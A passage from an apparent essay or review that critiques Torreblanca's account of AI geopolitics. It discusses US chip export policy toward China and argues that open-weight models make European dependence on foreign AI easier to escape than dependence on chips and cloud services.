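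Hardware fits his account better, because a government can stop a shipment of chips much more easily than a download. But in December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Torreblanca describes states that will give up economic growth to hold back a rival, whereas here the American government put revenue ahead of holding China back.

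Open-weight models also weaken his comparison between AI and oil. A country that imports oil has to keep buying it, but a European company can keep using a model it has downloaded. The company would still need chips and would have to check the model for security flaws and political censorship, and it might have to rely on China for the next version. Europe can therefore escape its dependence on foreign models more easily than its dependence on foreign chips and cloud services, which suggests that limited public money would do more for European sovereignty if spent first on computing capacity.
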